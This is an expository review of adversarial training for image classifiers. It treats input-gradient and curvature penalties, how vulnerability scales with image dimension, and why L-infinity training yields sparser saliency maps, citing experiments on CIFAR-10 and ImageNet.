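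For a two-class linear classifier, the L1 norm of g is ‖w‖₁ times the probability of the wrong class, so the first-order penalty is the exact penalty with the loss's slope held at its value on the clean image. A deep network has a different gradient at every image, so the penalty favours any weights that make the loss flat around the training images, rather than shrinking one fixed set of weights.

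### Older penalties on the input gradient

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalised the input gradient g in 1991, long before anyone had found adversarial examples in deep networks. They reasoned that a classifier slightly less sensitive to its input should do better on new data. They called the method double backpropagation because one backward pass computes g and another differentiates the penalty on g with respect to the weights (Finlay and Oberman, 2019, *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*).

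Drucker and LeCun used the squared L2 norm. The attack calculation also produces a squared norm if the attacker has no fixed limit on the change δ but maximises the increase in loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2a), where a is a constant and ‖δ‖ is the L-infinity norm. To first order, the maximum is (a/2)‖g‖₁².

In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that training with random noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical penalty on how sharply a function varies. The noise η averages to zero, so the first-order term g·η does too. The leading term that remains depends on the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For uniform noise in the L-infinity ball, the average rise in the loss is about

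(ε²/6) · trace(H),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Halving the radius cuts this penalty to a quarter, but it only halves the adversarial penalty, so the gap between random noise and the worst change widens as the ball shrinks.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) gave an early derivation of a gradient penalty from the min-max problem in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the loss with its linear approximation, solved the inner maximisation for a general Lp limit, and found that the L-infinity case gives FGSM and an L1 penalty on the gradient. They thought this penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions in pixel space alike, so they mainly tested the L2 version. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, Lyu and colleagues never compared the penalty with training on attacked images, so the equivalence of the two remained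 untested.

### Testing the equivalence

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran that comparison on CIFAR-10. All their networks had six convolutional layers of 64 channels, each followed by batch normalisation and ReLU units, and a final linear layer. They trained many copies, varying the method and its strength:

- a penalty on the L1 or the L2 norm of the input gradient;
- an equal mixture of clean images and one-step attacks, under an L-infinity or an L2 limit;
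- PGD with seven steps from a random start;
- a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which limits how differently the class scores respond to the input.

For each network, they measured average gradient norm, accuracy on clean images, and vulnerability (the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change).

If the first-order formula is right, an L1 gradient penalty should give the same results as training on one-step L-infinity attacks of matching strength, and an L2 penalty the same as training on L2 attacks. The curves for each pair matched closely. PGD training also gave nearly the same curves, although it takes seven steps and could have been affected by any curvature in the loss. Across all these methods, the average L1 norm of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was. The methods also reached much the same compromise between accuracy and vulnerability, but the cross-Lipschitz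 penalty did worse at high strengths.

The choice of norm hardly mattered either. Once Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rescaled the radii by d^(1/p), the L1 and L2 penalties gave almost identical curves. Their explanation is that the two norms rise and fall together. If the gradient's coordinates behave like independent draws from one normal distribution, then

‖g‖₁ ≈ √(2d/π) · ‖g‖₂,

which for CIFAR-10 means that the L1 norm is about 44 times the L2 norm, however large the gradient is. The measured ratio was nearly constant and did not depend on the training method. Penalising either norm therefore lowered the other. A method that made gradients sparse would break this proportionality.

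These experiments support the first-order formula, but under favourable conditions. The test attacks could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. A loss that is nearly linear over this distance may curve considerably over the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

### Growth with the size of the image

The same formula predicts how vulnerability depends on the number of pixel values, d. Take a single neuron connected directly to every pixel value. Standard initialisation draws its weights at random with variance 1/d, which keeps its output at about the same size for any d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the L1 norm of the weights is about

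d × 1/√d = √d.

An L-infinity attack makes all d small effects add up, so it can shift the output by about ε√d. With normally distributed weights, the average L1 norm is about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for an ImageNet image. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 attack shifts the output by about 1.4, while the output is typically no larger than 1. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the effect to grow in proportion to d but did not allow for the weights getting smaller as d increases.

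Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU units. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. More connections mean more paths, but the initialisation makes the weights on each path smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. The gradient's L1 norm therefore grows with √d for any arrangement of these layers. The proof covers networks at initialisation and excludes residual networks, whose shortcut connections skip layers.

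To see what happens after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained one network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, all with the same number of weights. The gradient's L1 norm still grew with √d, so going from 32 to 256 pixels per side made it about eight times as large. Clean accuracy did not depend on the image size.

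This growth is avoidable, because the copied pixels contain no new information. A network could average each group of copies and then classify the original image. A gradient of 0.6 split over 64 copies would be 0.6/64 for each, leaving the L1 norm at 0.6. Ordinary training does not produce this solution, but PGD training seems to come close. As PGD training became stronger, the growth with √d flattened and eventually disappeared. Accuracy began to fall only when the growth was nearly gone. From then on, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every image size, as if the network had first shrunk the image back to 32 pixels.

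In a 12-class subset of ImageNet with about 80,000 images, PGD-trained networks reached a better compromise on the original photographs, at 256 pixels per side, than on smaller versions of them.

The choice of layers also affects vulnerability. Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their mean, uses smaller weights than random initialisation would. In theory, enough average pooling makes vulnerability independent of d. Trained networks with average pooling were less vulnerable than others of similar accuracy, but more vulnerable than the theory predicts. Their gradients grew about tenfold during training. PGD training left gradients larger on test images than on training images, so the penalty's effect does not fully carry over to new data.

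### Where the linear approximation breaks

The next term in the expansion of the loss involves the Hessian. For a sign step, with s = sign(g),

ℓ(x + εs) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + (ε²/2) sᵀHs.

Every coordinate of s is 1 or −1, so its L2 length is √d. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of H, meaning the strongest upward curvature in any direction, then sᵀHs is at most dν, and

(ε²/2) sᵀHs ≤ (ε²d/2) ν.

The factor ε²d/2 is 1.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 18.5 for ImageNet at 4/255, so halving the radius does not make up for the larger image. The first-order term is at most ε√d‖g‖₂, which grows more slowly with d. If the curvature and the gradient's L2 length stay the same, the second-order term can therefore be larger relative to the first-order term on a larger image. The second-order bound is pessimistic, because it is reached only if s points exactly along the direction of strongest curvature.

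A small gradient at the image therefore does not guarantee a small loss at the corner. One reason is that the cross-entropy loss is almost flat when the network is confident. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 5 and an attack lowers it by 6. Before the attack, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of only 0.0067, so the first-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.04. It actually rises by 1.31, and the prediction becomes wrong.

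The network itself can also be nonlinear. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of input space, but its gradient jumps where one region meets the next. Suppose the loss along some direction rises with a slope of 0.1 for the first 0.01 and a slope of 50.1 after that. At a distance of 8/255, a linear approximation from the gradient at the image gives a rise of 0.003, but the actual rise is about 1.07. Finlay and Oberman therefore add a term to the first-order bound to account for the largest error of the linear approximation. Guaranteeing a correct prediction then requires a small gradient, a small approximation error and a loss well below the level at which the network would make a mistake.

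Even if the class scores are exactly linear in the ball, the input gradient of the loss mixes their gradients in proportions that depend on the current probabilities. According to *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), the resulting direction is usually not the one in which the scores are most sensitive. An attack with several steps can approach that direction, because each step changes the probabilities and therefore the mixture. FGSM and the gradient penalty use only the first mixture. In the supplement, Roth and colleagues conclude that neither can in general protect against iterative attacks.

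### Penalising curvature and non-linearity

If curvature is what the gradient penalty misses, adversarial training should reduce it. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that a short period of adversarial training reduced curvature sharply. They took a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, trained it for 20 more epochs on attacked images, and estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 test images before and after. Because a ReLU network's curvature is concentrated at its kinks, they made these estimates by comparing gradients a finite distance apart.

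After adversarial training, weak attacks are almost as effective as strong ones. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The first-order approximation is thus much more accurate after adversarial training than before it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also work out what curvature costs. Let c be the rise in the loss that would change the prediction, and suppose that the loss is quadratic near the image. The shortest change that fools the network then has an L2 length of at least

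(‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, this bound is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero. It falls to 0.73 at ν = 1, 0.36 at ν = 10 and 0.13 at ν = 100, even though the gradient stays the same. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature. The average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

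"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" tests whether lower curvature causes the robustness by penalising curvature directly. Its method, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient a short distance away, in a direction where curvature tends to be high. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a residual network trained with CURE kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and zero after ordinary training. On a wider network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. The paper describes the methods as on par, which is generous given a gap of four to seven points. Still, lower curvature clearly accounts for much of the robustness.

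It may seem odd that this works at all, since CURE does not penalise the size of the gradient. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, offer an explanation based on the largest error of the linear approximation in the ball:

γ(x) = max { |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ| : ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε }.

The loss at any point of the ball is then at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ(x). They argue that making γ and the clean loss small is enough, because a small γ also limits the gradient. One way to see this is to take the FGSM step backwards, to x − ε · sign(g). The loss there is at most ℓ(x) − ε‖g‖₁ + γ(x), and cross-entropy is never negative, so

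ε‖g‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ(x).

A loss that is close to zero at the image and nearly linear around it has no room for a steep slope.

Qin and colleagues measured γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It was around 10 with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 with four or more. An error of 10 is far larger than the loss from random guessing among ten classes, which is 2.3, so for networks trained with one or two steps, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the worst loss in the ball.

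Their own method, local linearity regularisation, penalises γ together with the slope towards the point where the linear approximation is worst. Finding that point takes a search, but a shorter one than PGD training uses. The results below are for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All four networks use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a weak attack (%) | Accuracy under the strongest attack (%) |
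|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | 88.1 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| CURE | 84.5 | 49.4 | 45.5 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.3 | 56.4 | 52.8 |

Adversarial training did best under the weak attack but lost eight points under the strongest one, while local linearity regularisation lost less than four. On ImageNet at 4/255, local linearity regularisation reached 47% and trained five times as fast as adversarial training. A penalty can therefore match PGD training if it covers both the slope and the error of the linear approximation, but it is then no longer a pure gradient penalty, and computing it again requires a search of the ball.

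### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Roth and colleagues prove an exact equivalence for deep networks, though with a different penalty. It acts on the Jacobian J, a table whose k-th row is the input gradient of the score for class k. The operator norm of J is the largest change in the scores that an input change of size one can produce:

‖J‖_{p,q} = max { ‖Jv‖_q : ‖v‖_p = 1 }.

The norm p limits the input change, and the norm q measures the change in the scores. If both are L-infinity, the operator norm is the largest L1 norm of any row. For example, if two scores have input gradients (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.4, 0.3), their L1 norms are 0.9 and 1.0. The operator norm is 1.0, so no attack at 8/255 can move either score by more than 0.031. If p is L-infinity and q is L1 or L2, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard.

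The power method approximates it by alternating between two passes. A forward pass finds how the scores respond to the current input change, and a backward pass finds the input change that pushes the scores furthest in that direction. PGD alternates between the same passes. The two procedures coincide under these conditions:

1. The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the whole ball lies inside one linear region.
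2. The step size is infinite, so that each step forgets the previous point and lands on the edge of the ball.
3. The attack maximises the Lq norm of the difference between the scores on the clean and the attacked image.
4. Both p and q are 1, 2 or infinity.

The penalty depends on the data, because J differs between images. It doesn't use the correct label, so the theorem's training objective is closer to TRADES than to the min-max objective. Standard PGD training meets neither the condition on the step size nor the one on the attack's loss.

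The first condition is also strict, since a ball of the usual radius probably crosses many linear regions. Roth and colleagues argue that the Jacobian only needs to stay roughly constant in the ball, and they tested this on CIFAR-10. In adversarially trained networks, the linear approximation remained good up to the radius used in training. Networks trained with the operator-norm penalty were as robust as adversarially trained ones with the same clean accuracy. Penalising the norm of each layer's weights, which does not depend on the images, gave almost no robustness. Most of these results concern the L2 case, where the operator norm is the largest singular value of J, so they are weaker evidence for the L-infinity ball.

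### How close a gradient penalty comes to PGD training

Early comparisons at the usual radii favoured PGD training. Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with a squared L1 gradient penalty and attacked 1,000 images with four methods. At 2/255, the penalised network had an error of 18.5%, compared with 16.8% for a network trained with PGD at that radius. At 8/255, the errors were 58.7% for the penalised network and 46.0% for one trained with PGD at that radius. They put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points, but their results show 12.7 points at the larger radius. The penalised network took less than half as long to train. It also had a much lower clean error, 9.0% compared with 16.3%, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

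Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer on ImageNet. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, using clean images only. Their loss was

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · ε‖g‖₁,

with ε = 4/255 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. This is the first-order formula with one and a half times the usual weight on the penalty. They compared it with three-step PGD training of the same network at 4/255, and attacked both with AutoAttack.

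| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| PGD | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

Training with the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training at 4/255, with about 63% of the computation. The robustness appears genuine, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks made almost no difference. The result contradicts the general conclusion of Roth and colleagues that a gradient penalty cannot protect against iterative attacks.

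The gap between the methods grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Each doubling of the radius multiplies the gap by roughly three to four, which is about what a missing second-order term would produce. This pattern is only suggestive, because the gap is in accuracy rather than loss and the PGD network had trained only at 4/255. A heavier penalty narrowed the gap at 4/255 to 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

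Smooth activation functions were essential. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the residual network ResNet-50 with ReLU and with two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean (%) | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | PGD: clean (%) | PGD: AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
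| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

The choice of activation hardly affected PGD training, but the penalty failed with ReLU, probably because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks. Double backpropagation does not account for these jumps, so a step that should lower the penalty may raise it. The penalty did work with ReLU networks in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who tested against much weaker attacks, and by Finlay and Oberman. Finlay and Oberman estimated the penalty from the loss at two separate points, which may capture some of the jumps.

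The penalty also avoided catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training with a random start collapsed after 43 epochs on the same Swin-B, while training with the penalty stayed stable for all 100. The two methods are the same to first order, but the gradient penalty is never negative, so it lacks the shortcut that FGSM training has.

Adversarial training is thus close but not identical to a gradient penalty in smooth networks at small radii. The penalty also reduces curvature in Swin-B, an effect the first-order formula does not suggest. The average size of the Hessian fell from about a million to 0.79 with the penalty and to 0.75 with PGD training. The average L2 norm of the gradient at the clean images was 0.31 for both.

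The networks differ elsewhere in the ball. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines from clean images to attacked ones. Very close to the clean image, the PGD-trained network had the higher loss. Further out, the penalised network's curvature rose sharply, its gradient grew faster, and its loss overtook that of the PGD-trained network. They also continued training with the penalty applied at random points near the image, chosen by adding Gaussian noise, but this raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

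## Why the L-infinity norm favours sparse input gradients

In linear models, the L1 penalty from L-infinity adversarial training can give weak pixels zero weight, as in the two-point example. In a deep network, the penalty acts on the input gradient, here the derivative of a class score or probability with respect to the pixel values. The gradient could therefore become sparse, with a few large coordinates and the rest close to zero.

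Researchers often display the input gradient as a picture, called a saliency map, to see which pixels a prediction depends on. The maps of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks are usually cleaner and concentrate on object outlines. The most developed explanation covers two-layer networks and starts from total variation, a measure of how much a function changes.

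### Total variation and the length of the boundary

Let u(x) be the output of a classifier for two classes, where 0 stands for one class, 1 for the other, and values in between express uncertainty. Its total variation is the average size of its gradient over the images:

TV(u) = average of ‖∇u(x)‖.

Suppose each image has two pixel values and the images are spread evenly over a square of area one. The classifier's output is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and it rises steadily across a vertical strip of width h. The gradient has size 1/h inside the strip and zero outside it. The strip covers a fraction h of the square, so the total variation is h × 1/h = 1, whatever the width. As h shrinks to zero, the output becomes a jump from 0 to 1 at a vertical line of length 1, and the total variation equals the length of that line.

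An output that rises gradually has many contours, one for each level t between 0 and 1. Its total variation is the average length of these contours, a result known as the coarea formula.

### Adversarial loss as ordinary loss plus total variation

For one simple loss, adversarial training penalises a version of total variation exactly, at any radius and for any classifier. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, use the absolute error, |u(x) − y|, with labels y = 0 and y = 1. If y = 0, the loss is u(x), so the worst point in the ball is the one where u is highest. If y = 1, the loss is 1 − u(x), so the worst point is the one where u is lowest. The attack therefore raises the loss by

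- (highest u in B(x)) − u(x), if y = 0;
- u(x) − (lowest u in B(x)), if y = 1.

Averaging these increases over the images and dividing by ε gives the nonlocal total variation, TV_ε(u). By construction,

adversarial loss = ordinary loss + ε · TV_ε(u).

"Nonlocal" means that the penalty depends on the whole ball, not only the gradient at its centre. In a one-pixel example, the output rises linearly from 0 at pixel value 0.4 to 1 at 0.6, a slope of 5, and the ball has radius 0.05. At 0.45, the attack raises the output by the radius times the slope, 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. At 0.38, the slope is zero, but the attack can move the pixel to 0.43 and raise the output to 0.15.

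For a sharp classifier, the attack raises the loss by 1 on each correctly classified image within ε of the boundary and leaves it unchanged on every other image. If the classifier gets 4% of images wrong and another 10% lie within ε of its boundary, its adversarial error is 14%. The penalty thus counts correctly classified images in a band along the boundary. Shortening the boundary or moving it to where images are rare lowers this count.

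This also smooths the boundary. Bungert and colleagues prove that under an L2 limit there is always an optimal classifier whose boundary has no corners, even if the data consist of finitely many points.

### Length under an L-infinity limit

The width of the band depends on the shape of the ball. Under an L-infinity limit in two dimensions, an attack can move a point anywhere in a square with sides of length 2ε. It can reach a vertical boundary from a distance of ε, but it can reach a 45-degree boundary from a distance of √2 · ε by moving the point to a corner of the square. The band around a diagonal boundary is therefore 41% wider, so the boundary incurs 41% more penalty per unit of length.

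In any number of dimensions, the width of the band is ε‖n‖₁, where n is the L2 unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. This width is anisotropic, meaning that it depends on direction. It is ε if the boundary depends on a single pixel value and ε√d if it depends equally on all d pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. Under an L2 limit, the width is ε in every direction.

For example, suppose that a classifier's decision boundary in the plane must cross from the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 to the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, and that the data do not determine its direction. The shortest crossing from the origin is perpendicular to the lines and ends at (0.4, 0.8). Its ordinary length is 0.89, and its L-infinity length, the sum of its horizontal and vertical extents, is 1.2. A vertical crossing to (0, 1) has length 1 by both measures. An L2 penalty therefore selects the slanted boundary, while an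 L-infinity penalty selects the vertical one, on which the prediction depends only on the first pixel value, x₁.

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that the nonlocal penalty Gamma-converges to an anisotropic length of this kind, weighted by how common images are, as the radius goes to zero. Gamma-convergence is defined so that the minimisers of a sequence of problems approach a minimiser of the limiting problem.

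### The classifier that two-layer networks select

These results concern arbitrary functions and, in the limit, unlimited data. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend them to two-layer ReLU networks trained on finitely many images. Such a network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

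The training objective, with n training images, is

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ε · TV_ε(f) + (λ/2) Σⱼ (aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖₂²).

The last term is ordinary L2 weight decay. The theorem describes what happens to the best network under this objective when

- the number of images n and the number of neurons m go to infinity;
- ε and λ go to zero, while λ/ε approaches a fixed positive number α;
- ε shrinks slowly enough that (log n)^(3/2) / (ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) also go to zero.

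Setting m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) meets all these conditions. Lunk and colleagues prove that some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a Bayes classifier, meaning here a function with the lowest possible average loss on the full distribution of images. If there are several, the limit is one that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α[f].

The second term, the Barron semi-norm, measures the complexity of f as the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network that computes f, including infinitely wide ones. For an L2 attack, the average L2 norm of the gradient replaces the average L1 norm.

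The main idea of the proof is to divide the whole objective by ε. As ε goes to zero, the loss in excess of its minimum, divided by ε, goes to infinity unless the function is a Bayes classifier. The other two terms stay finite and determine which Bayes classifier is selected. Finite networks can approximate the selected function because the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, whatever the image size.

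For a linear function with weights w, the selection rule reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. Li and colleagues found the same two norms when they derived the limit of gradient descent on linear classifiers. With α = 1, the sum is 2 for the weights (1, 0) and 2.41 for weights of the same L2 length along the diagonal.

### A two-dimensional example

Lunk and colleagues tested the selection on a square running from −1 to 1 in each direction. In its outer part, each point has a 90% chance of belonging to one class, so the data determine the best prediction. In an inner square with sides of length 1, both classes are equally likely, so every boundary there is equally accurate. The boundary only has to enter the inner square at one corner and leave at the opposite one.

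In an experiment with 2,000-neuron networks trained on 1,000 points, ordinary training gave a ragged decision boundary that followed individual training points. Total-variation training and adversarial training with an L-infinity radius of 0.24 both gave short boundaries with sections parallel to the axes. With an L2 limit, the boundary ran roughly along the diagonal.

The theory predicts the L2 result, because the diagonal has a length of 1.41 and a path along two sides of the square has a length of 2. It does not fully explain the L-infinity result, because the L-infinity length of the diagonal is √2 × √2 = 2, the same as that of a path with one horizontal and one vertical section, or of any staircase between them. Total variation is therefore the same for all these paths when the corners are fixed, so the complexity term, the size of the radius or the optimiser must have determined which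 one was learned. The experiment shows that the choice of norm changes the boundary, but it is weaker evidence that an L-infinity penalty actively favours axis-parallel boundaries.

### Hoyer sparsity

To compare gradients in thousands of dimensions, Lunk and colleagues use Hoyer sparsity. For a vector g with d coordinates, it is

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1).

Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all coordinates have the same nonzero absolute value and 1 if only one is nonzero. For g = (2, −3, 6), the L1 norm is 11 and the L2 norm is 7, so the Hoyer sparsity is (√3 − 11/7)/(√3 − 1), or about 0.22. For (0.1, −0.2, 6) it is about 0.93, although no coordinate is exactly zero.

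Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant leaves Hoyer sparsity unchanged. This matters because adversarial training shrinks gradients, which would raise a simpler measure, the share of coordinates below a fixed threshold, even if every coordinate shrank by the same factor. Hoyer sparsity uses the same ratio of norms as the participation ratio that Mehouachi and Jabari used to study catastrophic overfitting, and one rises exactly when the other falls.

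Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,096 neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The radius was 0.0587, which is about 15/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each Hoyer sparsity score, the last column below describes a simpler gradient with the same score, in which some coordinates have equal magnitude and the rest are zero. The last row gives the expected score of random noise.

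| Training | Hoyer sparsity | Equally large coordinates that would give the same score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | 0.12 | 78 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 | 65 |
| Total variation | 0.22 | 61 |
| No network: independent normal noise | 0.21 | 64 |

Both methods clearly made the gradients less even, but calling them "sparse" overstates the result. A score of 0.20 to 0.22 is about what a vector of independent normal values would get. The ordinary network's gradients were more even than such a vector, and adversarial training made them about as uneven.

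Larger networks showed the same trend. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several L-infinity radii, using five random seeds per radius and the same weight decay for all runs. As the radius grew, the average L1 norm of the gradient fell and Hoyer sparsity rose. Even small radii, which barely changed clean accuracy, lowered the L1 norm considerably and left more coordinates close to zero. ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

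Two further experiments on ResNet-18 tested other possible causes of sparsity. Increasing weight decay in ordinary training hardly changed Hoyer sparsity. Adversarial training under an L2 limit changed robust accuracy and the gradient's L1 norm, but the gradient's Hoyer sparsity did not change significantly and fell as the radius grew. This is the best evidence that the L-infinity ball matters, because it separates the effect on gradient size from the effect on sparsity.

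Adversarial training may also make more gradients sparse than the theory predicts. With several classes, total-variation training penalises the gradient of each class score only on images of that class. Yet on a photograph of a hummingbird, the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores were also sparser in adversarially trained networks. This is only one photograph, but the cross-entropy loss may explain the result, because its gradient combines the gradients of all the class scores.

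### Sparse attributions

An attribution divides a prediction among the pixel values. Integrated Gradients, a common method, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies each coordinate of that average by the difference in pixel value between the two images. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that L-infinity adversarial training makes these attributions sparser too.

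For one-layer models, the effect has been traced to the threshold already seen in linear classifiers, where ε is compared with a pixel's association with the label, the average of yxᵢ. If the pixel is independent of the others within each class and its association is weaker than ε, a training step shrinks its weight on average. The further the association falls below ε, the faster the weight shrinks.

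They also proved that, for these models, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest L1 norm of an attribution inside the ball. That attribution divides the change in loss between the original image and an altered one among the pixel values. The worst attack moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, so all the contributions are positive and their L1 norm is the total rise in loss.

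Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 for perfectly even attributions and close to 1 when a few pixels receive nearly all the attribution. They compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the network's weights. The table gives the increase in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients attributions over ordinary training, with the percentage-point loss of clean accuracy in brackets. The Mushroom and Spambase datasets contain tabular features, not images.

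| Data | Model | Adversarial training | L1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.081 (0.6) | 0.022 (1.5) |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

The two methods are nearly equal in logistic regression, where the gradient is a multiple of the weights, but adversarial training has a much larger effect in the convolutional networks. A likely reason is that sparse weights do not make a deep network's gradient sparse. Even a convolutional filter with a single nonzero weight responds to nearly every pixel position.

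In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) measured larger effects on the gradient itself. They used FGSM to train EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Radius, on images scaled to a standard deviation of one | Gini index (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 46.5 | 89.0 |
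| 0.01 | 56.7 | 90.5 |
| 0.05 | 62.0 | 84.1 |
| 0.10 | 65.5 | 78.9 |

Independent normal noise has a Gini index of about 41%, so these gradients are clearly sparser than noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images gave much less clear maps than adversarial training did.

Mehouachi and Jabari found that gradients also become concentrated when FGSM training collapses, so a sparse map from one-step training could be a symptom of catastrophic overfitting. Such overfitting seems unlikely at the smallest radius in the table, 0.01, which is less than 1/255 if the original standard deviation was about 0.25. The Gini index had already risen by ten points at that radius. At the larger radii, a test against PGD would help to rule out overfitting.

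Gong and colleagues also trained a network adversarially on images with shuffled labels. It gave the same output for every image, so its input gradient was zero everywhere. Networks can memorise shuffled labels under ordinary training, but adversarial training penalises total variation. A constant output has no total variation, and avoiding the penalty evidently outweighed any gain from memorising the labels.

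### From an L1 penalty to a sparse gradient

The total-variation account explains these results in deep image classifiers only if L-infinity training penalises the L1 norm of the input gradient at the perturbation radii used in practice, an L1 penalty makes these classifiers' gradients sparse, and training finds the solution with the lowest penalty.

The L1 penalty is fairly well justified. It is exact for the absolute error in the limit of small balls, and it holds to first order for any differentiable loss and any number of layers. Lunk and colleagues prove their theorem for total-variation training, which differs from standard adversarial training when the loss is cross-entropy. This difference probably matters little. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a multiple of the gradient of the score, so both have the same Hoyer sparsity at any image. The two methods also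 gave similar results in the experiments on frogs and ships.

The vanishing radius is a more serious problem, because the theorem describes a choice between equally good Bayes classifiers, and there may be only one. With cross-entropy there is never more than one, because the expected loss is a strictly convex function of the score wherever images occur. If two different functions both had the lowest average loss, a function halfway between them would have a lower one. The limit is therefore the same for every norm. With the absolute error, there is a choice only where both classes are equally likely. This happens in the inner square of the two-dimensional example, but it is rare for photographs.

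Real datasets are also far from the large-sample limit that the theorem describes. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and a radius of 8/255, the quantity (log n)^(3/2) / (ε√n) is about 5, and the theorem requires it to go to zero. Reducing it to 0.1 at the same radius would take about a billion images. These numbers are a rough guide, because the theorem gives rates without constants.

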